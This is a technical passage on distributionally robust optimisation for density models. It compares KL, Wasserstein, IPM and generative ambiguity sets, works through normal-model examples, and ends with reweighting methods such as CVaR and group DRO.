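min over q of max over θ of KL(P_θ‖q) = max over w of I(Θ; X)

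This is the redundancy-capacity theorem. Redundancy is the coding theorist's term for regret, which *Minimax Filtering via Relations between Information and Estimation* (2013) defines as the expected length of a code minus the entropy of the source. *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (2012) credits the theorem to Gallager and Ryabko and describes capacity as the "radius" of the set. The best model is then the centre, and every member of the set lies within that radius of it in KL divergence.

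*Information-Theoretic Foundations for Machine Learning* (2024) states the theorem for a compact and convex set. Adding mixtures to make a set convex does not change the worst regret, because a model's regret on a mixture never exceeds its highest regret on the mixture's components. Capacity is always finite when there are finitely many outcomes, but it can be infinite for continuous data, in which case every model has infinite worst regret.

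The optimal model is the average of the members under the best weights. For the two coins, these weights are 0.6 for the coin that always lands heads and 0.4 for the fair coin, so the probability of heads is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. The mutual information is H(0.8, 0.2) − 0.4 = 0.722 − 0.4 = 0.322 bits, or log₂(5/4). *Minimax Rényi Redundancy* (2017), which extends the theorem to a broader family of divergences, includes a channel with the same capacity.

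A stronger version of the theorem, by Merhav and Feder, largely rules out the possibility that such a model sacrifices ordinary cases for one extreme distribution. *Minimax Filtering via Relations between Information and Estimation* explains that, under this version, the optimal code also has close to the lowest possible redundancy for most of the other sources. "Most" is measured by the weights that achieve capacity, so sources with little weight can be exceptions.

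For high-dimensional data, protecting a model against a short list of known shifts adds very little regret. With N possible distributions, an equal mixture of their densities has a regret of at most log₂ N bits on each. Protecting a model of CIFAR-10 pictures against a thousand alternatives would add at most 10 bits per picture, or 0.003 bits per dimension, if the model could represent the mixture.

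Minimising worst log loss over the same kind of list can make a model much worse on one group for a very small gain on another. Suppose that clean pictures have an entropy of 3 bits per dimension and noisy ones 6, and that no picture belongs to both groups. An equal mixture of the two distributions has a regret of 1 bit per picture on either group. The model that minimises worst log loss gives clean pictures a total weight of about 2⁻⁹²¹⁶, which lowers the loss by 1 bit on each noisy picture but raises it by 9,215 bits on each clean one. The loss on clean pictures is then 6 bits per dimension, the same as on noisy ones.

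Pope and colleagues found a milder version of this pattern in flow models. Training only on perturbed images, which approximates minimising the worst-case log loss, raised the NLL of clean images much more than training on both clean and perturbed images did.

### Comparing the ambiguity sets

The table compares five ways to define the set around a reference distribution P₀ that has a density. The last column gives the worst regret of a model that equals P₀ exactly.

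| Set | Condition on P | Can include inputs that P₀ excludes | Can include point masses | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL ball | KL(P‖P₀) ≤ ρ | No | No | At most ρ |
| Reversed KL ball | KL(P₀‖P) ≤ ρ | Yes | Yes | Infinite |
| Wasserstein ball | W(P, P₀) ≤ ρ | Yes | Yes | Infinite |
| Total variation ball | At most a share ρ of the mass differs | Yes | Yes | Infinite |
| Fixed moments | Same mean and covariance as P₀ | Yes | Yes | Infinite |

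A point mass is a single value with positive probability. No density model can match one, so even a small point mass makes the regret infinite.

Another disadvantage of sets with fixed moments is that they include distributions far from the reference even when the moments have to match almost exactly, as Blanchet and colleagues point out.

### KL balls

If a model equals P₀, its regret on a shifted distribution P is KL(P‖P₀). This is at most ρ for every P in the KL ball, so the exact reference density is robust without robust training.

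No other model has a lower worst regret. To see why, divide the data space into many regions with equal probability under P₀. For each region i, let P_i shift some probability towards that region, by the same amount each time, so that KL(P_i‖P₀) = ρ. These distributions average out to P₀, and for any model q

average over i of KL(P_i‖q) = ρ + KL(P₀‖q)

The average regret is therefore at least ρ, so the worst regret is too. Only q = P₀ achieves ρ, and maximum likelihood would find the same solution with unlimited data and a flexible enough model.

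The same ball looks more threatening when measured by log loss. Blanchet and colleagues describe the adversary as raising the weight of points with above-average loss and lowering the weight of the rest. For a bounded loss ℓ and a small ball, the result is

max over P of E_P[ℓ] ≈ E_P₀[ℓ] + √( 2ρ · Var_P₀(ℓ) )

The NLL of a normal distribution is unbounded, but the approximation still works well in the 100-dimensional standard normal example. The standard deviation of the NLL there is 7.07 nats, so a radius of 0.02 nats gives a predicted rise in log loss of 1.41 nats. The exact worst case raises every variance by 2.9% and the log loss by 1.43 nats. Higher entropy, which no model could avoid, accounts for 1.41 nats of this increase, and regret accounts for only 0.02.

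Real models are inexact, and their errors can grow under a shift. Suppose a rare kind of input has a true frequency of 1%, but the model assigns it a probability of 0.01%. The model's regret on the reference distribution is 0.05 bits. If the true frequency rises to 10%, the new distribution is 0.21 bits from the reference in KL divergence, but the model's regret is 0.86 bits. KL divergence does not obey the triangle inequality, so the two smaller numbers do not limit the third. Robust training by reweighting could help by forcing the model to learn the rare inputs better.

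When P₀ is the training set itself, a KL ball around it contains only reweightings of the training examples. Husain (2020), in *Distributional Robustness with IPMs and links to Regularization and GANs*, notes that such a ball usually excludes even the distribution that produced the training set, since that distribution is typically continuous. Regret is also unusable in this setting because it is infinite for every density model, though the log loss of the reweighted examples remains finite.

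### Wasserstein balls

A Wasserstein ball can include distributions of pictures slightly brighter or noisier than any in the training set, but it also includes distributions that no density model can match. For example, rounding thermometer readings to one decimal place moves each by at most 0.05, but it puts all the probability on multiples of 0.1, and every density model has infinite regret on such a set of point masses. The same problem arises at any positive radius, because the adversary can round more finely. Minimising worst-case regret over the ball therefore doesn't single out a best model.

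Cheng and colleagues' description of the adversary helps to show where the infinity comes from. When P₀ has a density, they replace the search over distributions with a search over transport maps T, which send each point x to a new place T(x). In the penalised version of the problem, the adversary solves

max over T of E_P₀[ ℓ(T(x)) − ‖T(x) − x‖² / (2λ) ]

where a larger λ permits larger moves. In Cheng and colleagues' example, the reference is a two-dimensional standard normal distribution and the loss is the first coordinate. The worst map then moves every point by λ along the first axis.

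With the NLL as the loss, the problem measures worst log loss. To get regret, we have to subtract the entropy of the moved data. For an invertible map with derivative matrix J_T, the change-of-variables rule gives

regret = E_P₀[ −log q(T(x)) ] − H(P₀) − E_P₀[ log |det J_T(x)| ]

A map that moves every point by the same amount has determinant 1 and leaves the entropy unchanged, so log loss and regret rise equally. If the map instead squeezes points together, its determinant is small, and the last term increases the regret without limit as the data approach a point mass. The two objectives are therefore increased by opposite changes. For example, when the model and the data are both normally distributed, the adversary for log loss stretches the data away from the mean.

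For pictures with 256 brightness levels, the regret is finite but can still be large. Rounding every coordinate to a multiple of 8 moves it by at most four levels. A model that spreads its probability smoothly over neighbouring levels would then waste about 3 bits per dimension, because it would still assign probability to the seven levels in eight that never occur. A user probably wouldn't want protection against this, since the model can still distinguish ordinary pictures from strange ones.

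The worst-case log loss can also be infinite if the loss grows faster with distance than the penalty for moving data. Under N(0, 1), a point at distance r from the mean has an NLL of about r²/2. With a W1 radius of 0.1, moving 1% of the data by 10 units adds about 0.5 nats to the expected loss. Moving 0.01% by 1,000 units stays within the same radius and adds about 50 nats. W2 penalizes the squared distance, so the worst-case loss stays finite in this example.

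One way to avoid these extremes is to change the transport cost. Wen and Yang (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Generative Ambiguity Modeling*, point to recent work on Sinkhorn balls, which add an entropy term to the transport cost and include continuous adversarial distributions. The entropy term rules out point masses if the entropy is measured against a continuous reference. Blanchet and colleagues describe another variant in which the adversary can both move and reweight points, which combines the two kinds of shift but does not exclude point masses.

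### Balls built from test functions

An integral probability metric (IPM) compares two distributions through the averages of a set F of test functions:

d_F(P, P₀) = max over h in F of ( E_P[h(x)] − E_P₀[h(x)] )

W1 is the case in which F contains all functions with slope at most 1. A larger F can detect more differences, so the ball of a given radius is smaller. The ball contains only P₀ if F contains every bounded function, and it contains every distribution if F contains only constants.

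Husain proves that, for any choice of F, the worst expected loss over the ball equals the ordinary expected loss plus a penalty. The penalty splits the loss ℓ into two parts:

penalty = min over ℓ = ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ of [ max ℓ₁ − E_P₀[ℓ₁] + ρ · Θ(ℓ₂) ]

Θ(ℓ₂) is the smallest factor by which F, together with all mixtures of its functions, must be stretched to contain ℓ₂. The first part limits what the adversary can gain by reaching the function's highest value, and the second limits its gain according to how far it can move.

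For example, take the loss sin 2t + t, a normal reference distribution with mean 0, and a W1 ball of radius 1. The steepest slope is 3, so earlier results limit the rise in loss to 3. Splitting the function into its sine and linear parts gives a limit of 2, because the sine part can rise at most 1 above its average of 0 and the linear part, which has slope 1, can also rise at most 1.

Putting the whole loss in the second part, apart from a constant, gives a simpler upper bound of ρ times a measure of the loss function's complexity. When the loss is the NLL, this measure is a familiar property of the density model:

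| Metric | Test functions | Multiplier of ρ when the loss is the NLL |
|---|---|---|
| W1 | Slope at most 1 | Greatest length of the model's score |
| Total variation | Values between −1 and 1 | Half the range of the NLL |
| Fisher IPM | Root-mean-square value at most 1 | Standard deviation of the NLL |
| Sobolev IPM | Root-mean-square slope at most 1 | Root-mean-square length of the score |

The Fisher and Sobolev averages are taken over a distribution that the modeller chooses. For W1, robust training amounts to penalising steep log-densities. Accurate densities can be very steep, so this penalty can push the model away from the true density.

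Husain's theorem covers only bounded functions on a compact space. An image model's negative log-likelihood (NLL) meets these conditions if the model's density is continuous and never zero on the permitted pixel range, but a normal distribution's NLL on the whole real line fails both. The theorem applies to NLL but not to regret, because it treats the loss as a fixed function of the input. Regret subtracts the entropy of the shifted distribution, which changes with the shift.

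### Errors against a moving target

Husain also proves a result for f-GANs, a family in which the discriminator estimates an f-divergence between the data and the generator's distribution Q. With H for the set of available discriminators, and f\* for the convex conjugate of f, the error is

GAN(P, Q) = max over h in H of ( E_P[h(x)] − E_Q[f\*(h(x))] )

This is a moving-target error, because the comparison is with the shifted data P rather than with the reference. If the same functions H define the ambiguity set, then for every P in the ball

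GAN(P, Q) ≤ GAN(P₀, Q) + ρ

The proof uses the fact that shifting the data from P₀ to P changes the average of any function in H by at most ρ. The extra term in the bound doesn't depend on the generator, so minimising the bound is the same as training an ordinary GAN. Restricting the discriminators enlarges the ball but makes the error less informative, since a weaker discriminator misses more differences. In its 2020 meta-review of Husain's paper, NeurIPS called the general IPM theorem a solid improvement on earlier work and the GAN part "more tentative".

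If the ambiguity set and the error both use W1 on an unbounded space, the best model is P₀ itself, with a worst-case error of ρ. No model can do better, because the ambiguity set contains copies of P₀ shifted by ρ in opposite directions. These copies are 2ρ apart, so by the triangle inequality every model is at least ρ from one of them.

So an exact copy of the reference is optimal for W1 error over a W1 ball, just as it is for regret over a KL ball. Any advantage of robust training in these settings must come from limited data or an imperfect model. *Robust Generative Adversarial Network* (2020) trains GANs against a Wasserstein ball and, like Sinha and colleagues, replaces the fixed radius with a penalty because the fixed-radius problem is typically intractable. New IPM sets are still appearing, as in *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Targeted Integral Probability Metrics for General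 Data Processes* (2026).

### Sets made of generative models

Another approach lets the adversary choose only among distributions that a generative model can produce. In *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Diffusion Ambiguity Modeling*, Wen and Yang (2025) define the set as all diffusion models whose score-matching loss on the reference data is at most a budget ε. Their 2026 paper extends this to VAEs and other models trained by likelihood:

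minimise over w: max over θ of E_{P_θ}[ℓ(w, x)], subject to J(θ, P₀) ≤ ε

The parameters of the model to protect are w, the adversary's generator is P_θ, and its reconstruction loss is J. Wen and Yang prove that KL(P₀‖P_θ) is at most J plus terms that do not depend on θ. One of these terms depends on the entropy of the reference distribution, so ε is not itself a KL radius.

This is the reversed KL divergence, which allows the generator to produce inputs outside the reference data. It is a loose restriction on its own. With a radius of 0.05 nats, the generator can keep 95.1% of the reference distribution and place the other 4.9% of its probability anywhere. The radius mainly limits how much of the reference data the generator can leave out, so the generator's architecture and training have to keep the added inputs realistic.

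The algorithm alternates between the adversary and the protected model. The adversary raises the expected loss of its samples minus μJ. The multiplier μ increases when J exceeds the budget and decreases otherwise. Changing θ changes which samples appear, so the method uses policy gradients, a technique from reinforcement learning, and treats the diffusion steps as a sequence of actions. The adversary then generates a dataset, and the protected model trains on it.

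Wen and Yang tested the method on forecasting from hourly electricity records. They trained on 438 sequences from California in 2023 and 2024, and tested on data from other years in California and from Texas, Queensland and the United Kingdom.

| Method | Average squared error | Worst test set |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.0450 | 0.0946 |
| DRO with a Wasserstein ball | 0.0342 | 0.0879 |
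| DRO with a KL ball | 0.0288 | 0.0831 |
| Ordinary training with extra diffusion samples | 0.0271 | 0.0834 |
| Wasserstein ball in a generator's code space | 0.0230 | 0.0681 |
| Generative ambiguity set | 0.0163 | 0.0509 |

The generative set gave the lowest error on all 14 test sets. But just adding ordinary diffusion samples to the training data achieved about 62% of the average improvement, and did better on average than DRO with a KL or standard Wasserstein ball, so much of the gain may come from more varied data.

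Forecasting and the image classification in Wen and Yang's other test both have a target to predict, so neither test shows whether the method would protect a density estimator. In principle, one could use the NLL as the loss. If the adversary is a flow, its density is available, and one could estimate regret directly by averaging log p_θ(x) − log q(x) over its samples. The adversary would need a limit on how sharply it can concentrate probability, or it could approach a point mass.

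The existing guarantees would not automatically apply. Wen and Yang's convergence theorem assumes a loss with an upper limit, and the NLL may not have one. They also show that if the generator approximates the true worst case only to within a Wasserstein distance Γ, the additional error is at most Γ times the steepest slope of the loss. For the NLL, that slope is the largest norm of the score, which may be infinite.

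## Whether guarantees for robust classifiers apply to log-likelihood

Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) offers theorems as well as training methods. Because the theorems hold for any loss on a data point, they appear not to need labels. The negative log-likelihood (NLL) of a density estimator is such a loss, so the guarantees for robust classifiers should hold for density estimators too.

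The argument leaves out the conditions that the theorems place on the loss. It also assumes that people who use density estimators want a low worst-case NLL. The work of Sinha and colleagues is a good test case because its duality formula, training method and certificate place different conditions on the loss.

### Duality needs no labels

Blanchet and colleagues define DRO for a loss ℓ(θ, ξ), where ξ can be any random vector. Sinha and colleagues also start from a general data point Z. They assign an infinite transport cost to changing a label, but this term is unnecessary when there are no labels.

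Their formula turns the search over distributions into a separate search for each data point. For a W2 ball of radius ρ around P₀,

max over P of E_P[ℓ(Z)] = min over γ ≥ 0 of ( γρ² + E_P₀[φ_γ(Z)] )

φ_γ(z₀) = max over z of ( ℓ(z) − γ‖z − z₀‖² )

Here γ is the price that the adversary pays per unit of squared distance, and φ_γ(z₀) is the highest loss, net of that price, that the adversary can get from the point z₀. (The original formula has ρ in place of ρ² because it uses the squared distance without taking the root.)

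Half of the formula follows directly from the definition of φ_γ, which gives ℓ(z) ≤ φ_γ(z₀) + γ‖z − z₀‖² for every pair of points. Averaging over the optimal transport plan from P₀ to P gives E_P[ℓ] ≤ E_P₀[φ_γ] + γρ², so every γ ≥ 0 gives an upper bound on the worst-case loss, whatever the loss is. The other half states that minimizing this bound over γ makes it exact, and it requires the loss and the transport cost to be continuous. The NLL of a continuous density that is never zero meets the condition on the loss.

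The bound also applies to a fixed model and a fixed test set. P₀ then consists of the test examples, so there is no sampling error. The bound limits the average NLL under any attack that moves the examples by at most ρ in root-mean-square distance, which includes the usual attack that moves each example by at most ρ. This part of the theory carries over completely, but it is useful only if φ_γ is finite and computable.

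### Smoothness and sharp densities

For a deep network, finding the maximum in φ_γ is generally about as hard as finding the worst adversarial perturbation. Sinha and colleagues avoid this difficulty by assuming that the loss is smooth, meaning that its gradient changes by at most L per unit of distance. Subtracting γ‖z − z₀‖² from the loss lowers its curvature by 2γ in every direction. If 2γ exceeds L, the resulting function is concave and has a single peak, which gradient ascent will find.

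In their experiments, each training step draws an example, perturbs it with 15 steps of gradient ascent, and then updates the model at the new point. If the loss is also smooth in the model's parameters, this procedure provably converges to a stationary point of the penalised problem. In an experiment on MNIST, the inner problem was concave for 98% of the training images. Networks with ReLU units violate the smoothness assumption because their gradients are discontinuous, so Sinha and colleagues recommend smoother units.

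The NLL of a normal model with mean m and standard deviation s in n dimensions is

−log q(x) = (n/2) log(2πs²) + ‖x − m‖²/(2s²)

The negative log-likelihood of a Gaussian with standard deviation s has curvature 1/s² everywhere, so the penalty γ must exceed 1/(2s²). This threshold is 0.5 for s = 1 and 5,000 for s = 0.01. A sharper density needs a larger penalty, so the guarantee covers only smaller shifts.

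Setting the penalty γ too low also has worse consequences than it does for a classifier. With a classifier, the worst perturbation becomes hard to find, and the method turns into a heuristic like ordinary adversarial training. With the normal model, φ_γ becomes infinite, because the adversary's gain from moving a point farther grows faster than the penalty. Training with a fixed γ therefore keeps s above 1/√(2γ), however concentrated the data are.

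A deep flow may have no usable threshold. In the attacks on GLOW, the average NLL of CIFAR-10 pictures rose about 109 times as much under a four-step perturbation as under a one-step one. If the NLL were quadratic, the factor could be at most 16. If the attacks came close to the worst case, the curvature must increase with distance from the picture, so a penalty that is large enough near the picture can be far too small a little further away.

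### Robust fitting of a normal distribution

The whole problem has an exact solution for the normal model. Suppose the data follow N(0, σ²I) in n dimensions, where I is the identity matrix, and the adversary can choose any distribution within W2 distance ρ of this one.

The expected NLL depends on the data only through their mean squared distance from m. By the triangle inequality, a shift of W2 size ρ can raise the root-mean-square distance from any fixed point by at most ρ. For m = 0, this distance is σ√n before the shift, so the worst mean squared distance is (σ√n + ρ)². The adversary achieves this by scaling all the data about their mean by 1 + ρ/(σ√n). Any other m would give a larger distance before the shift, so the robust model's mean stays at 0.

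The duality formula gives the same answer. At price γ, the adversary's best move is to push a point x outward by x/(2γs² − 1), which yields

φ_γ(x) = (n/2) log(2πs²) + γ‖x‖²/(2γs² − 1)

On average ‖x‖² is nσ², and the bound is lowest at γ = (1 + σ√n/ρ)/(2s²), which is always above the smoothness threshold.

It remains to choose the s that minimises the worst-case NLL,

(n/2) log(2πs²) + (σ√n + ρ)²/(2s²)

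Setting the derivative to zero gives ns² = (σ√n + ρ)², so

s = σ + ρ/√n

With n = 100 and σ = ρ = 1, the robust model has s = 1.1. Its average NLL is 0.85 nats higher than the exact model's on clean data and 0.97 nats lower in the worst case. This gain is small compared with the 10.5 nats by which the exact model's NLL rises in the worst case. The other 9.5 nats come from the higher entropy of the shifted data, and no choice of model can remove them. The worst-case distribution is N(0, 1.21·I), which the robust model matches exactly, in line with the maximum-entropy result for worst-case log loss.

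In *Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks*, Bai, Jiang and colleagues (2023) treat the usual limit on how far each point can move as a Wasserstein ball. The ball uses the distance W∞, which is the largest movement in the best transport plan. W1 and W2 balls of the same radius allow stronger attacks because they limit only the average movement.

Bai and colleagues show that, for small ρ, the worst-case loss rises by about ρ times an average length of the loss gradient. When the loss is the NLL, the gradient is the score with its sign reversed. The table applies this result to the exact normal model, again with n = 100 and σ = ρ = 1.

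| Ball | Which average of the score's length | Predicted rise in NLL | Exact rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| W∞ | Mean | 9.98 | 10.48 |
| W2 | Root mean square | 10 | 10.5 |
| W1 | Maximum | Infinite | Infinite |

The theorem assumes that the loss has bounded slope. The NLL of a normal model does not, but the formula still works well here for W∞ and W2. In the W1 row, φ_γ is infinite for every γ because the NLL grows faster than the transport cost.

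Bai and colleagues also found that an attack on a classifier should not perturb images the model already misclassifies, since moving them further gains nothing. Under the NLL, moving an already unlikely point further can still raise the loss, and an attacker limited to a W2 ball moves the most atypical points furthest.

### Directions with little variance

The example with equal variances understates what robust training can do. Nguyen, Kuhn and Mohajerin Esfahani (2018), in *Distributionally Robust Inverse Covariance Estimation*, allow any covariance matrix. Their ambiguity set contains all normal distributions within a W2 distance ρ of the normal distribution with the sample's mean and covariance. This set is not convex, but they prove that the min-max problem is equivalent to a convex problem that has the smoothness threshold as a constraint.

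The robust model keeps the principal directions of the sample covariance and increases the variance in each, without changing their order. Let σ_i be the standard deviation of the data in direction i and s_i that of the robust model. Solving the convex problem one direction at a time shows that s_i(s_i − σ_i) is the same in every direction and that the squares of the increases s_i − σ_i add up to ρ².

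For example, suppose that 99 directions have a standard deviation of 1 and one narrow direction has 0.1, with ρ = 1.

| | Exact model | Robust model |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation in the 99 wide directions | 1 | 1.10 |
| Standard deviation in the narrow direction | 0.1 | 0.38 |
| NLL on clean data, relative to the exact model | 0 | +1.7 |
| Worst-case NLL, relative to the exact model on clean data | +60.5 | +10.5 |

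Robust training now lowers the worst-case NLL by 50 nats and raises the NLL on clean data by 1.7 nats. Most of this gain is a reduction in model error. In the exact model's worst case, the adversary stretches the data about elevenfold in the narrow direction, which raises the data's entropy by only 3.3 nats, so about 57 of the 60.5 nats are regret. Photographs have many narrow directions, so robust training could help image models far more than the example with equal variances suggests.

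The estimator also helps when data are scarce. If there are more dimensions than samples, the sample has no variance in some directions. Maximum likelihood then has no solution, because narrowing the model in those directions raises the likelihood without limit. The robust model always has positive variance. For large samples, a radius proportional to one over the square root of the sample size is enough for the ball to contain the true distribution with any chosen confidence.

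Nguyen and colleagues describe their objective as the worst case of Stein's loss, which for normal distributions is twice the regret. They leave out one term as an irrelevant constant, but it contains the determinant of the true covariance matrix, which varies across the ball, so they minimise the worst log loss instead. In the example, the worst regret would be infinite for every model, because a ball of radius 1 includes normal distributions with no variance in the narrow direction.

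### Bounded losses

The certificate of Sinha and colleagues covers future data as well as the training set. With probability at least 1 − e^(−t) over the choice of N training examples, the worst-case loss in a ball around the true distribution is at most

γρ² + (average of φ_γ over the training set) + error term

This bound holds for all models in the class, all radii and all penalty weights at once. Part of its error term is proportional to M√(t/N), where M is the largest absolute loss of any model in the class on any input. The theorem assumes that M is finite, because otherwise a rare kind of input missing from the training set could have an unlimited effect on the expected loss.

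Like Husain's theorem, this theorem does not cover normal models of unbounded data. The NLL of a normal model at its mean also falls without bound as s approaches zero, so the theorem would need a lower bound on s too.

Classifiers can also violate the assumption of bounded loss, because classification log loss grows without limit as the probability of the correct class approaches zero, though bounded inputs and weights cap it. An image model's NLL can also be capped, but the cap may be very high. GLOW averaged 320 bits per dimension under a four-step attack, so its M is at least that large. With CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images and 95% confidence, M√(t/N) is then at least about 2.5 bits per dimension, compared with an average NLL of 3.4 on clean images. The theorem multiplies this by an unspecified constant and adds a second term that grows with the complexity of the model class. Sinha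 and colleagues acknowledge that such bounds may be too large for security-critical applications.

Mixing an image model with a uniform distribution bounds its loss. Suppose q assigns a probability to every picture with 256 brightness levels, so its NLL cannot be negative, and let u be the uniform distribution over all such pictures. On clean data, the NLL of the mixture ½q + ½u is at most 1 bit per picture higher than that of q. On any input, it is at most 8 bits per dimension plus 1 bit per picture. This reduces the term M√(t/N) to about 0.06 bits per dimension. A detector would gain very little, since a score of 8 bits per dimension is still far above that of an ordinary picture and would trigger a false alarm.

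For unbounded data, a model with heavier tails keeps the worst case finite even in a W1 ball. For example, the Laplace distribution has density exp(−|x|/b)/(2b), so its NLL is log(2b) + |x|/b, which has slope at most 1/b. An adversary limited to a W1 ball of radius ρ can raise the average of |x| by up to ρ, so the robust model has b = E|X| + ρ. For standard normal data and ρ = 0.1, b rises from 0.80 to 0.90. Whether the guarantee applies therefore depends on the modeller's choice of density family.

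### Repeated adversarial training

Pope and colleagues analysed adversarial training for normal distributions before they tested it on flows, and some of their conclusions differ from the min-max solution. They first derive the most damaging perturbation of length ε. If a point lies at distance d_i from the mean along a principal direction with variance λ_i, the perturbation along that direction is

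δ_i = d_i/(νλ_i − 1)

where ν is at least one over the smallest variance and gives δ the length ε. This is the adversary's move in the duality formula, with ν = 2γ. The push is strongest, relative to d_i, where the data vary least. With equal variances it points straight outward.

Pope and colleagues then model adversarial training as a series of rounds. In each round, the attacker pushes every point outward and the learner refits the model, which multiplies the variance by 1 + α. After k rounds, the variance is σ²(1 + α)^k. With n = 100 and ε = 1, α is about 0.21. They prove that, with enough rounds, the drop in log-likelihood from an attack becomes arbitrarily small.

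This unlimited growth comes from two features of the analysis. Each round perturbs data that earlier rounds have already perturbed, whereas standard adversarial training starts from the original data each time. The derivation also drops a factor of 1/σ, so the perturbation grows in proportion to the model's standard deviation. With a fixed ε, repeated perturbation would raise s by only about ε/√n per round. Over fifty rounds, s would grow from 1 to 6, compared with 116 under the published formula.

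If every round starts from the original data, s stops growing after the first round, because the worst push is outward whatever s is. The variance settles at 1.2095, just below the 1.21 for the W2 ball. A larger variance would reduce sensitivity, but cutting the average drop in log-likelihood from 10.5 nats to 1 would require a variance of about 10.5 and raise the NLL on clean data by 72 nats.

Pope and colleagues also claim that adversarial training fails against a universal perturbation, a single vector δ that the attacker adds to every input. The most damaging δ lies along the direction of least variance. Refitting the model to the shifted data moves its mean by δ but leaves its covariance unchanged, so the attacker can repeat the attack with the same effect.

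This is true of repeated refitting, in which the model always prepares for the previous attack. In the min-max problem, a single model has to withstand every perturbation of length ε, including both δ and −δ, so moving the mean doesn't help. The mean stays in place and the variance grows by a finite amount. For equal variances the solution is

s² = σ² + ε²/n

When the variances differ, the robust model raises the smallest ones to a common floor, adding ε² of variance in total. In the example with one narrow direction and ε = 0.5, the variance in that direction rises from 0.01 to 0.26 and the others do not change. The damage from the worst universal perturbation falls from 12.5 nats to 0.5, while the NLL on clean data rises by 1.1. So training against universal perturbations can work well if the learner solves the min-max problem instead of training only against the most recent attack.

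### KL balls and small samples

Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Distributionally Robust Parametric Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, build a KL ball around a fitted model instead of the training set, so the distributions in the ball can give probability to outcomes that have not been observed. These distributions all belong to the same exponential family as the fitted model, such as the normal, gamma or Poisson family. This reduces the min-max problem to an optimisation over finitely many variables, which is convex for many common models.

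The theorem concerns a response Y given an input X, so as stated it needs something like a label. But it also covers density estimation, since X may have only one possible value, and Y is then simply an unlabelled data point. For zero-mean normal distributions with equal variances, the adversary chooses the largest variance v that satisfies

(n/2)( v/σ² − 1 − log(v/σ²) ) ≤ KL radius

and the robust model adopts it. With n = 100 and σ = 1, a radius of 0.97 nats gives v = 1.21, the same model as a W2 ball of radius 1.

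If the radii shrink to zero as the sample grows, the robust estimate converges to the true parameters, at least when X has finitely many possible values. Any advantage over maximum likelihood must therefore appear in small samples. Nguyen and colleagues tested this by simulating counts that depend on ten input variables and measuring the KL divergence from the true distribution to the fitted one. With 50 samples, the robust method reduced the divergence by 70% compared with maximum likelihood and by 15% compared with the better of two standard penalties on large parameters. With 500 samples, the reductions were 22% and 6%.

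These figures probably overstate the robust method's advantage. In each run, every method used the settings that gave the lowest divergence from the true distribution, which a real user would not know, and the robust method had two settings to adjust while the penalties had one. The training data also came from that same distribution, so the gains show that the method helps with small samples, but they don't show that it protects against a shift.

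### A bound for flows

*Multi-Scale Architectures Matter*, a paper on flow-based lossless compression, derives something close to a certificate for a learned density. In this model, neural networks output the mean and standard deviation of normal distributions. If no network's output changes by more than L times the change in its input, then *Multi-Scale Architectures Matter* (2022) bounds the change in log-likelihood by

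L · δ · √n · C

where δ√n is the length of a perturbation that changes each of n coordinates by δ. The factor C grows with the fifth power of a limit b on quantities inside the model, among them the inverse of its smallest standard deviation.

The bound doesn't require labels, but doubling b can make it 32 times larger. It would be useful only if training kept both L and b small, much as Barrett and colleagues did for VAEs. This would again limit how sharp the density can be.

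### What a low worst-case loss gives up

A low worst-case NLL protects only against failures in which perturbed or shifted ordinary data receive too low a density. The adversary in the duality formula does not perturb anomalies to make them look ordinary, so no choice of penalty or radius certifies a detector against attacks that raise likelihood.

Protection against low densities can also make a detector miss anomalies. Suppose an anomaly resembles ordinary data in the 99 wide directions of the earlier example but lies ten standard deviations (a distance of 1) from the mean in the narrow direction. If each model's threshold passes 95% of ordinary data, the exact model flags almost every such anomaly, while the robust model flags about 13%.

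An ordinary input that an attacker has pushed by 1 in the narrow direction looks just like this anomaly, so no density model can accept one and reject the other. The modeller decides whether to accept or reject both by choosing the transport distance. If movement in the narrow direction counted ten times as much, robust training would widen all directions by the same proportion, and the detector would rank inputs as the exact model does. But the guarantee would no longer cover an attacker who pushes every input by 1 in that direction.

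## Protecting subpopulations by reweighting the data

Some distribution shifts change how often each kind of data appears without changing the individual data points. For example, someone might train a language model mostly on news and then use it on restaurant reviews. Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) prepares a model for such shifts by giving more weight to the training examples on which the model does badly.

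### How the adversary sets the weights

In *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2018), Duchi and Namkoong protect a model against every distribution in an f-divergence ball around the training distribution P₀. The adversary chooses a weight w for each data point Z, equal to the ratio of the shifted density to the original one:

max over w ≥ 0 of E_P₀[w(Z) ℓ(θ; Z)], subject to E_P₀[w(Z)] = 1 and E_P₀[f(w(Z))] ≤ ρ

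The adversary needs neither labels nor a list of subpopulations. Duchi and Namkoong concentrate on the family

f_k(t) = (t^k − kt + k − 1) / (k(k − 1))

in which k = 2 gives half the chi-squared divergence and the limit k → 1 gives the KL divergence. For k above 1, they reduce the search over all weights to a search over one number η:

worst loss = min over η of ( c · E_P₀[ (ℓ − η)₊^κ ]^(1/κ) + η )

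Here κ = k/(k − 1), c = (1 + k(k − 1)ρ)^(1/k), and the subscript + replaces negative values with zero. Only losses above η count, so protecting against reweighting means controlling the model's largest losses.

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the limiting case with κ = 1 and c = 1/α. It equals the mean loss on the fraction α of the data with the highest loss. The adversary can multiply the weight of any example by up to 1/α, so it can put all the weight on any subpopulation that makes up at least a fraction α of the training distribution.

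The table shows both kinds of adversary at work on ten texts with an average loss of 3.2 bits.

| Loss of each text | Number of texts | Weight in a chi-squared ball of radius 1 | Weight under CVaR with α = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 bits | 8 | 0.53 | 0 |
| 6 bits | 1 | 2.09 | 5 |
| 10 bits | 1 | 3.66 | 5 |
| Worst-case average | | 5.76 bits | 8 bits |

Group DRO limits the adversary to groups that the modeller has defined in advance:

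minimise over θ: max over groups g of E[ℓ(θ; Z) | Z in g]

The adversary can mix the groups in any proportion but cannot change the weights within a group. Since the loss on a mixture is an average of the group losses, the worst mixture consists of a single group.

### What the protection costs

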